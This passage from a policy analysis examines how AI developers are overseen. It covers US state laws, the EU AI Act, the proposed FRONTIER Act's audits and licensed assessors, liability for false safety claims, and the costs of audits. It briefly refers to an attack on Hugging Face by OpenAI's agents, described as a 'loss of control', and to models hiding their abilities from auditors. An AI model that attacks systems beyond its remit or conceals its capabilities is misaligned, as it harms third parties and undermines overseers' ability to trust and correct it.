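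| Law | Who has the main duties | Required outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
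| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Tests of the model by independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and keep them secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their own models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

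The developer chooses the evaluator, who tests the model but does not audit the company. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk. The AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and the developer cannot veto the choice or set the experts' fees.

The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

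### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would give developers more duties as they grow. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. These incidents include theft of model weights and "loss of control" of a model. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

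A developer counts as "large" if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside party each year for a compliance audit. A developer counts as "very large" if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would need a compliance audit as well as a continuing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

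A developer has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to reach a higher tier. One that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If it used its models only internally, it wouldn't have to publish model reports either. This is a serious gap, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers had not released.

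| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What it checks | Whether the developer substantially followed its own framework | Whether the framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough |
| Who does it | A competent outside party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
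| Who hires the assessor | The developer | The developer |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require on-site review | The same, but the developer's restrictions must be narrowly tailored |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |
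| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues | The same |

The compliance audit would be more useful than a check against rules the developer had written alone, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer could still loosen anything above the minimum. It would have up to 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons, so it could start relying on the new rule before explaining it.

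Sending the IVO's report to the government and the developer at the same time is a useful protection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Under the bill, a developer could redact the public version for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but it could not soften the version the government receives. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on what it was allowed to see.

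Redaction rules are weaker for the compliance audit than for IVO reports, which the Commerce Department and the US Attorney General can both see in full. One clause gives both access to a redacted audit report, while another requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The Attorney General, who would bring most cases, appears to have no right to the full compliance audit. Congress could fix this by copying the rule for IVO reports.

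### How safe is safe enough?

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

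Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the developer passes. A second IVO makes the same estimates but puts the chance of disaster at 3%. The expected loss is now $300 billion, so the developer fails. Nobody can currently measure this chance precisely enough to show which IVO is right, and a developer choosing between them would prefer the first.

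The definition also compares only total costs and benefits. In the first IVO's example, a $10 million safeguard might halve the chance of disaster, saving $50 billion in expected losses, but the developer would already have passed without it. The IVO could still recommend the safeguard, but could hardly call it necessary to meet the standard. Comparing costs and benefits is a reasonable way to avoid banning every model that carries some risk, but a better test would be whether each further safeguard was worth its cost.

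After receiving a report, a developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about the recommended fixes. The IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on whether those steps were enough, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Commerce Department. The bill itself penalises a developer for failing to respond or misrepresenting its response, but not for honestly refusing to make the fixes. However, it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

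If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill's strongest power would then let the Secretary suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

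### Would the assessors be independent?

The developer would choose a licensed IVO and presumably pay it. The bill bans developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the ban appears only in the part on compliance audits. For IVOs, the bill leaves the rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department, though the department must find that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it.

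Even where the ban applies, it addresses only part of the problem, because the bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor or IVO, as factories in Gujarat could. The department could use its rulemaking power to assign IVOs to developers or set the IVOs' fees, but the bill requires a developer to "retain" an IVO, which suggests that Congress expects the developer to choose.

The risk of losing their licence gives IVOs a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is if the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix, and the safeguards were inadequate because the developer didn't make that fix. An IVO could also lose its licence for breaking its own assessment plan, losing its independence or failing to keep up with the technology. Gujarat's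 rules set similar penalties for auditors, but officials rarely checked the auditors' work. The bill lets the department re-check an IVO's work by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, but doesn't require regular or random checks.

The revocation rule could also make reports less useful. An IVO would be safer listing every conceivable weakness than naming only the few that mattered, because it could later show that it had reported the relevant one.

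The bill gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt an assessor that had done nothing wrong. But this immunity also protects careless assessors, so the licence is the main check on them. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports, but it lists fines only for developers.

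### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether "new" covers obligations states have already enacted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office removes much of that doubt by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

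Pre-emption of state AI laws is the most disputed part of the sponsors' plan. Their first version, a June discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would have restricted state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the restriction (summarized by the law firm Akin in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). The House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support that draft (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

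The sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the clause to cover fewer subjects, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. But the new clause has no expiry date, while the June version would have required Congress to revisit the question after three years. Critics who feared that federal law would displace state laws and then become outdated therefore have some reason to prefer the June version.

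California might also be unable to enforce its framework rules for months before the federal ones began. Nothing in the pre-emption clause delays it, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first compliance audit. The duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the department had licensed one able to take on a client. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement starts.

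The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard, and Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. The existing patchwork is small because California and New York have similar laws, but it would become more burdensome if several states each required an audit against a different list of requirements. One national audit would also use scarce assessors more efficiently. These are good arguments for a single federal audit, but weaker ones for stopping states from enforcing their existing rules before that audit exists.

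### Who supports what?

Supporters of the bill include Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group (Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation took a middle position in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass. After the Hugging Face attack, he sought to add requirements for containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

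Fathom, a nonprofit co-founded by Andrew Freedman, was promoting licensed private assessors before Congress began considering them. It backed a 2025 California bill, SB 813, which originally offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Such a reward can attract developers to a voluntary scheme, but it also encourages them to seek the easiest certificate. The FRONTIER Act doesn't need the reward because it makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers. It shields assessors, but not developers, from lawsuits.

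Developers have not always opposed state regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI fought the California law, but asked the state to toughen it after the Hugging Face attack. Developers have legitimate objections to compulsory audits, including the lack of agreed standards, the shortage of assessors and the risk of leaks. The bill addresses some of these objections by letting IVOs propose their own methods and hire specialist subcontractors. Audits could then start before standards exist, but different IVOs' verdicts would be hard to compare.

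The White House has preferred voluntary checks. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme under which the government can examine some frontier models before release. According to Akin's summary, the order shortened the examination period to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts, and rejected mandatory licensing or approval of models. The FRONTIER Act would license assessors, not models, so a developer would not need permission to release a model. But the Act would let the Secretary suspend a model, which goes well beyond a voluntary programme.

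In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On November 19, three House members released the outline of another AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

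The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *US HB9925* (2026), from the legislative tracker LegiScan, recorded no further action as of early September. On September 16, a bipartisan group of ten members urged House leaders to move AI bills immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act had not become law at the start of December. If this Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

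### What makes a false safety statement costly?

California's SB 53 has the broadest ban on false safety statements of the American laws and bills described here. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban applies to statements made anywhere, including in blog posts and interviews, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

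The FRONTIER Act's general ban is narrower. It covers only statements in the report that accompanies a new model, and only if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression. Very large developers would also face penalties for misrepresentations in their responses to IVOs. If a developer wrote in a blog post that "our model weights are protected against theft by criminal groups" without checking a second cluster that held a copy of the weights, California could argue that the statement was false and unreasonable. The federal government would have no case under the general ban, because the statement was not in a model report and the developer did not know it was false.

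If the federal bill displaced California's ban, developers could therefore face more audits but have more freedom to make careless claims. States could try to use their general consumer protection laws, which the bill preserves. Congress could easily close the gap by extending the federal ban to cover all public statements about catastrophic risk, and reckless violations as well as knowing ones.

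A ban on false statements is useful only if someone can discover them, and in defence contracting an insider usually did. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Other employees must rely on more general whistleblower laws.

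SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who gave the attorney general sensitive evidence that a safety report was false would be protected, but one who gave the same evidence to METR might not be. The gap may matter for the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, depending on what they disclosed and to whom.

The June draft of the federal bill had a section protecting AI whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act has none. The Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. That would not protect an employee much if only a few people at the company knew about the incident, because the employee could be easy to identify. The Act would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in place, because they restrict how a developer treats its staff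 and do not require it to disclose anything, though a developer might argue otherwise.

Under securities law, a company commits fraud if it knowingly or recklessly makes a materially false statement in connection with the sale of its shares. This applies to private companies raising money as well as to those on the stock market. Investors suing a company must usually also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

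The case against SolarWinds shows that specific claims about security are legally riskier than general praise. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into US government agencies, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds for misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including claims based on blog posts and press releases that praised the company's security in general terms. But the judge let the SEC proceed over a statement on the company's website that made specific claims about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

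On that reasoning, an AI developer faces little legal risk if it tells investors that it "takes security seriously", but more if it states that nobody can copy the model weights without a colleague's approval. The second claim is far more useful to outsiders, so securities law may push developers towards vaguer reports unless another law requires specifics.

### Could the False Claims Act apply to an AI developer?

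The False Claims Act could apply when a developer sells to the federal government, but many false safety claims would fall outside it because they have no connection to a government payment.

Suppose a federal agency buys 5,000 accounts from a developer that has falsely stated that its weights are protected. The developer supplies all 5,000 and invoices the agency for them accurately. To win a lawsuit, the government or a whistleblower would have to connect the false statement to something the agency was paying for.

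The most promising contract term is the Pentagon's clause -7012, because the Justice Department has already won settlements over it. If military staff enter controlled information into a model, the developer's systems that handle it must meet the clause's security requirements, or an equivalent standard for cloud services. A developer that billed the Pentagon while it knowingly processed that information on an unprotected cluster would be in a similar position to the contractors that settled. But the clause protects the government's information, and model weights belong to the developer, so a developer could comply fully on the systems that serve the Pentagon and still leave a copy of the weights unprotected elsewhere.

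A federal contract could also require a system card. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as model or system cards from the vendor. If a developer knowingly left a failed test out of a card that its contract required, the government could argue that the developer had used a false record to get paid. Whether the omission was material would depend on the purchase. A failed test of resistance to biological misuse would probably matter to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, but it might not matter to an agency buying a model to summarise letters.

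A general promise to obey all applicable laws would be harder to rely on. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so breaking the framework could also break that promise. But in *Escobar* the Supreme Court held that a requirement is not material just because the government calls it a condition of payment. A court would want evidence that a breach of California's AI law would have mattered to this agency.

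The developer might instead have made the false claim to win the contract. Courts allow cases on the theory that a lie in the bidding makes the later invoices fraudulent, even if those invoices are accurate. The best evidence of whether the claim was material would be the agency's own records. It probably was if officials had scored bidders on the security of their model weights or asked about it before signing, and probably wasn't if nobody had mentioned it.

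Developers that admit their weaknesses would be hard to sue under the Act. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly conceded that its security for its more capable models was not good enough. An agency that kept paying Anthropic after reading that would struggle to argue that it had expected better security. A developer that hid the same weakness could not use this defence.

Damages could be tiny or very large. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. Triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3, before penalties. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers. If a court treated one of those contracts as worthless, it could award up to $600 million.

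Agencies could make the Act much more useful by putting safety claims into their contracts. A contract might state, for example, that the developer has listed every copy of the model's weights, that nobody can access any copy without a second person's approval, and that the agency will withhold payment if either statement is untrue. The developer would then have to look for the second cluster before signing. If it signed without looking, a whistleblower could point to a specific false statement.

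## What would independent verification of AI developers cost?

A thorough yearly audit of a frontier AI developer would probably cost several million dollars, and continuous monitoring could raise that to nearly $20 million. Either sum is less than 1% of what the biggest developers spend on AI. For the smallest developers that the FRONTIER Act would require to hire an auditor, even the yearly audit could cost a third of revenue. These are rough estimates, based partly on defence contractors' costs. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant outsiders access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so there is no market price.

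Verification burdens a developer in four ways. The developer has to meet the standard, for example by securing a forgotten second copy of its model weights. It has to prove to an outsider that it has done so, which means paying the assessor and using a lot of its own staff's time. It may have to delay a release until the assessor has finished. It also takes a risk by letting outsiders see its secrets. People easily confuse the first two burdens, as they have in the argument over CMMC.

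### Why estimates of CMMC's cost differ so much

To get a CMMC certificate, the 60-person company that machines aircraft parts would have to replace its unvalidated file-sending tool and bring its workshop computers under control. It would owe these costs of meeting the standard even if no assessor ever visited. Proving that it meets the standard adds the costs of writing up its policies, collecting evidence, sitting through interviews and paying a C3PAO.

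In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense estimated that a small firm would spend $101,752 on its first outside assessment. Of that, $31,234 would pay for 120 hours of work by a three-person C3PAO team, and the rest for the time of the firm's managers and its outside IT provider. A small firm that assessed itself would spend $34,277. Both estimates assume that the firm passes the first time and has already paid for the required security measures.

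A news release from the federal Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) gives much higher figures. It puts total compliance costs at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and up to $388,600 for one that can assess itself, but gives no breakdown. *Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (Overwatch Tools, 2026), published by a company that sells compliance templates, points out that these are upper limits, not typical bills.

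Companies that sell to contractors often quote the assessor's fee alone. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage, puts it at $30,000 to $50,000. Another vendor, Summit 7, gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000 in *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* (2026). Poireault reports that the 302 contractors in CyberSheath's survey budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance.

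| Estimate | Amount | Assessor's fee | Other costs of proof | Cost of meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreVeil and Summit 7 | $20,000–50,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Department of Defense, self-assessment | $34,277 | None | Yes | No |
| Department of Defense, outside assessment | $101,752 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average budget in CyberSheath's survey | $155,204 a year | If the firm hired an assessor | Probably | Probably |
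| SBA, self-assessment | Up to $388,600 | None | Yes | Yes |
| SBA, outside assessment | Up to $593,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these figures are compatible. The Pentagon's estimate of the fee falls within the range vendors quote. Three years of the average budget comes to about $466,000, which lies between SBA's two totals. But that match may be partly luck, because the survey included large contractors and SBA doesn't specify whether its totals cover a certificate's full three years.

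The two agencies disagree more about how much a small firm saves when it no longer needs an outside assessor. The saving is $67,475 every three years on the Pentagon's figures and up to $205,200 on SBA's. The difference is hard to explain because SBA doesn't break down its figure, but firms may buy more preparation when they expect an inspection. PreVeil estimates that consultants charge $40,000 to $70,000 to prepare the documents. The Cyber AB (2026) says that it paid for a practice assessment, and that it carried out some exercises only to satisfy assessors' expectations.

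Fear of failing an assessment can also lead a firm to buy security it doesn't need. PreVeil describes a contractor that failed because of an internet-connected camera, which watched the door of a room where the company kept sensitive papers in a locked cabinet. Other firms that hear this story may replace their cameras and record the purchase as a security cost, even though they made it to satisfy an assessor.

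SBA published its $593,800 figure while praising a decision that removed only the outside assessment, so a hurried reader could conclude that the assessment alone costs that much. Summit 7 makes a smaller error in the opposite direction by treating the whole $388,600 as the cost of implementing the requirements, when some of that money must pay for the self-assessment.

The Pentagon counted both the cost of meeting requirements and the cost of proving compliance only for CMMC's Level 3, because Level 3 added new requirements. It estimated that a larger firm would spend $21.1 million to put them in place and another $4.12 million a year to maintain them. Proving compliance to DIBCAC, which charges no fee, would cost the firm $39,021. Over three years, meeting the new requirements would cost about 750 times as much as proving compliance.

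Frontier AI could be similar, since protecting model weights against foreign intelligence services would surely cost far more than checking the protection. But a compliance audit only holds a developer to safeguards it has already promised, so those safeguards aren't a cost of the audit, just as the machining company's new file-sending tool isn't a cost of CMMC. In an adequacy assessment, however, if the assessor finds that a developer's framework is too weak and the law requires a fix, the extra safeguards are a cost of the law.

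### A worked budget for an AI audit

Suppose 12 assessors spend 16 weeks at a developer and charge $10,000 per person per week. Their fee is $1.92 million. If the developer's staff spend time worth twice that fee on finding records, setting up access and answering questions, the total cost is $5.76 million.

The FRONTIER Act's audit duties would start at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $333 million a year. The audit would cost 1.7% of that annual spending. For a developer at the start of the "very large" tier, $10 billion over three years, it would cost 0.17%. Most developers in each tier would pay a smaller share because they spend more than the minimum. Even a fast-growing developer at the minimum would pay a smaller share, because its spending this year would exceed its three-year average.

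The rate of $10,000 a week is close to the $260.28 an hour that the Pentagon assumed for C3PAO assessors, which comes to $10,411 for a 40-hour week. The assumption about staff time is also reasonable. By the Pentagon's figures, a larger contractor's own costs are about 1.2 times the assessor's fee, and a small contractor's are about 2.3 times. With the Pentagon's hourly rate and those two ratios, the example would cost between $4.3 million and $6.5 million.

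The number of assessors and weeks is much less certain. A C3PAO assessment of a small contractor takes three person-weeks, and the example assumes 192. The embedded assessments of 2026 are a better guide. METR's study at Anthropic addressed one question and took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will involve six people for four months, or about 102 person-weeks if they work full time.

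The continuous scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose would take even more work. Suppose a developer has the audit of 192 person-weeks, a permanent team of six who work 48 weeks a year, and four extra reviews of 12 person-weeks each. The total is 528 person-weeks. Monitoring software might add $2.1 million a year, which is what the Pentagon expected to pay to run its CMMC database. That figure is only a placeholder, because a database of certificates is a poor model for software that monitors AI systems.

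The cost of each case in the table is based on the Pentagon's hourly rate and the assumption that the developer's staff time costs twice the assessors' fee. METR took no payment for its study, so the first row shows what similar work might cost at that rate.

| Case | Person-weeks of assessors' time | Assessors' fee | Total cost | Share of AI spending at the $333 million threshold | Share at the $3.33 billion threshold |
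|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, like METR's study | 28 | $0.3 million | $0.9 million | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| The size of Apollo's pilot | 102 | $1.1 million | $3.2 million | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Yearly audit | 192 | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Yearly audit if everyone's time costs three times as much | 192 | $6.0 million | $18.0 million | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Continuous monitoring | 528 | $5.5 million | $18.6 million | 5.6% | 0.6% |

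The amount of work affects the cost most. It differs nineteenfold between the first and last cases, while tripling the hourly rate only triples the cost. Using the high estimate of the developer's staff time instead of the low one raises the total by about half. Whoever writes the rules can therefore control the cost mainly by deciding which questions auditors must answer and how often.

The hourly rate could still be far too low, because the Pentagon's figure is for people who check passwords, encryption and paperwork. Someone who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities could probably earn far more by working for a developer, and the developer's own researchers are expensive too. The case with triple rates may be more accurate than the one with the sourced rate.

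Automation could lower the cost by reducing the hours of work. PreVeil proposes that small contractors upload evidence for AI systems to evaluate, with human assessors checking some of the results. It claims this would cut a contractor's total cost from $80,000–$130,000 to $10,000–$15,000 a year. PreVeil already sells AI-assisted software for preparing the documents, so it would profit from the change. AI developers' records are less standardised than contractors' answers to 110 fixed requirements. An auditor that used AI to read a developer's records might also depend on that developer's own models, as METR did when it analysed Anthropic's data.

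### Delay and the risk of leaks

Delay can cost more than the audit. Summit 7 reports that L3Harris Missile Solutions, a large defence manufacturer, gave its suppliers about 80 business days to produce certificates. A supplier that couldn't get an assessor in time might lose a contract worth many times the assessment fee.

An AI developer could face the same problem if it had to pass an assessment before each release. A developer at the very large tier's revenue threshold of $5 billion over three years earns about $32 million a week. If a new model would raise weekly revenue by 10%, each week of delay would cost $3.2 million in lost sales. A four-week delay would cost about $13 million, more than twice the cost of the yearly audit. The developer might also permanently lose customers to a competitor.

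Most auditing needn't delay releases. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is yearly, so the developer could keep releasing models during it. Assessors could also review management and security in advance, leaving only tests of the finished model for the weeks before release. If an assessor does find a serious fault, delaying the release benefits society, as the audit was intended to do.

The cost of a leak is harder to estimate. If letting assessors in raised the chance of someone stealing the weights by one in a thousand, and a theft cost the developer $1 billion, the added expected loss would be $1 million, or a sixth of the cost of the yearly audit. Nobody has measured the added risk or the loss from a theft, and much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. An audit could also make theft less likely. For example, assessors might find an unprotected second copy of the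 weights, and securing it might remove a much bigger risk than the audit added.

Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers who test their defences, all under strict terms. Such terms add to the cost of verification. If only two members of a 12-person team may see the training records, and only in a locked room at the developer's office, the audit will take longer.

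### Are there enough assessors?

A shortage of assessors would raise fees and lengthen delays. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) counted 103 third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs) in May 2026 and cited experts who said the Pentagon needed thousands to reduce fees and waiting times. By August there were more than 110, according to The Cyber AB, or about one for every 700 contractors with controlled information.

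But a C3PAO can field several teams, and Summit 7 calculates that there were enough assessors in April to form about 255 teams. It argues that the real bottleneck was contractors that weren't ready for an assessment. The Department of Defense expected about 2,600 outside assessments in the programme's second year. At one week per assessment, 255 teams could finish those in under three months, though larger contractors would take longer and not every assessor works full time. Meeting demand would have been harder in the later years, which had many more assessments.

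Fees are some evidence that assessors weren't yet scarce. The Pentagon's estimate of $31,234, published in 2024, was still within the range vendors quoted in 2026. But few contracts required a certificate by then, so this shows little about what C3PAOs would charge if tens of thousands of contractors needed one.

The rules also keep the price up. PreVeil complains that every assessment needs a team of three, even if the contractor is tiny and keeps all its sensitive files on one commercial platform. It says that allowing a single assessor would cut the fee by about two-thirds. By the Pentagon's figures, the fee would then be around $10,400. But a lone assessor would have no colleague to object to a lenient reading of the rules.

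Frontier AI needs far fewer assessors, but they are harder to find. If five developers needed continuous monitoring and another ten needed the yearly audit, the work would take 4,560 person-weeks a year, or about 100 people working full time. That is a small number compared with the 1,100 certified CMMC assessors, but many more people than the teams of about six that METR and Apollo have assigned to work inside AI developers.

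Training more assessors will take time. According to GAO, the leader of a CMMC assessment team needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. A similar rule for frontier AI would exclude almost everyone, because hardly anyone was auditing AI developers three years ago. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities, and suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack a skill. This would let a security auditor from another industry check who can access the model's weights while an AI specialist tests the model. It could also bring the average rate closer to the Pentagon's figure.

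The government would need some of the same people to check the assessors' work. Repeating 20% of the work at those 15 AI developers, the share that inspectors re-checked in Gujarat, would take 912 person-weeks a year and cost about $9.5 million. The government would also have to pay for an office to license assessors and keep records. For comparison, the Pentagon estimated that its CMMC database cost $4.6 million to set up.

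### Do fixed costs favour the largest companies?

Critics object that compulsory assessments help big companies, because the cost barely rises with company size. The Pentagon's own figures support this. It estimated that an outside assessment would cost a larger contractor $112,345, 10% more than it would cost a small one. A firm with $5 million in yearly sales would spend about 2% of them on the assessment, compared with about 0.02% for a firm with $500 million.

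CSIS points out that a company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it has earned anything from the Pentagon. An established contractor has already paid for most of this. Contractors that work for a fixed price can't bill the government separately for compliance, so they recover the cost only if they include it in future bids and win.

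Other evidence suggests that the cost is manageable, but it has gaps. About 80% of C3PAOs are themselves small businesses, and The Cyber AB notes that they met the same 110 requirements. But most are security specialists that wanted to enter this market, so they probably found the requirements easier to meet than a machine shop would. Poireault reports that in CyberSheath's survey, 53% of contractors called their compliance budget "just right" and 24% said it was more than enough. However, the survey would not have included companies that had left defence work because of the cost.

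Governments can help small firms while still requiring the assessment. CSIS suggests ten-year loans for the one-off costs, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency provide free advice and security services. GAO reports that more than 21,000 companies had joined the largest of these programmes by July 2025.

Assessors could also stop checking the same thing repeatedly. PreVeil complains that its storage platform has been through more than 100 customers' assessments, yet each new assessor examines it again. It wants the Pentagon to certify such platforms once, so that assessors need only check whether each contractor uses them properly. PreVeil would benefit from this change, but its argument is sound. It might also apply to AI, since several developers could rent computers from the same cloud company and share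 one assessment of its security.

For AI, the usual reply to the objection is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act would exempt nearly all AI companies, including those that only build products on other companies' models.

The cost would still be a problem for developers just above the threshold. A developer can enter this tier with revenue of just over $50 million in three years, or about $17 million a year. A $6 million audit would take 36% of that revenue, even if it were only 1.8% of the developer's AI spending. By contrast, continuous monitoring would take about 1% of revenue at the threshold for very large developers. A company that spends $333 million a year on AI while earning $17 million relies on investors' money and could probably find another $6 million. But it would have a good reason to stay just below the threshold, and the cost would barely affect its larger competitors.

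A better approach would be to require deeper audits of more advanced developers. Under the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend, only the most advanced developers would need more than a limited AAL-1 audit. If an AAL-1 audit took about as much work as METR's study, it would cost the smallest covered developer about $0.9 million, or 5% of its revenue, but it would miss more than a deeper audit. Lawmakers who wanted the same depth for every developer could instead fund the audits through a levy on AI spending. Each developer would then pay in proportion to its AI spending, whatever its own audit cost.

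## When can an AI developer's own report be relied on?

Readers can rely on an AI developer's own report if its claims are specific enough to check, and if a false claim would probably be discovered and harm the developer more than it helped. Scores on tests that outsiders can repeat come closest to meeting these conditions. Claims about the security of model weights, and about models used only inside the company, are furthest from meeting them.

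### When does honesty pay?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. On this view, people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. They need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. A company that cared only about money would therefore report truthfully whenever

chance of detection × loss if detected > gain from misreporting.

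Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, or about $960 million a week, and finds a problem in testing just before a release. Reporting the problem would delay the release and cost 1% of one week's revenue, about $9.6 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer saves money by hiding the problem even if detection is certain. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, which could reach $90 million over 90 days. With a fine that size, reporting costs less than the expected fine once the chance of detection exceeds 9.6 ÷ 90, or about 11%.

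| Gain from hiding the problem | Fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $9.6 million (1% of a week's revenue) | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $9.6 million | $90 million (90 days) | 11% |
| $96 million (10% of a week's revenue) | $90 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $96 million | $365 million (one year) | 26% |

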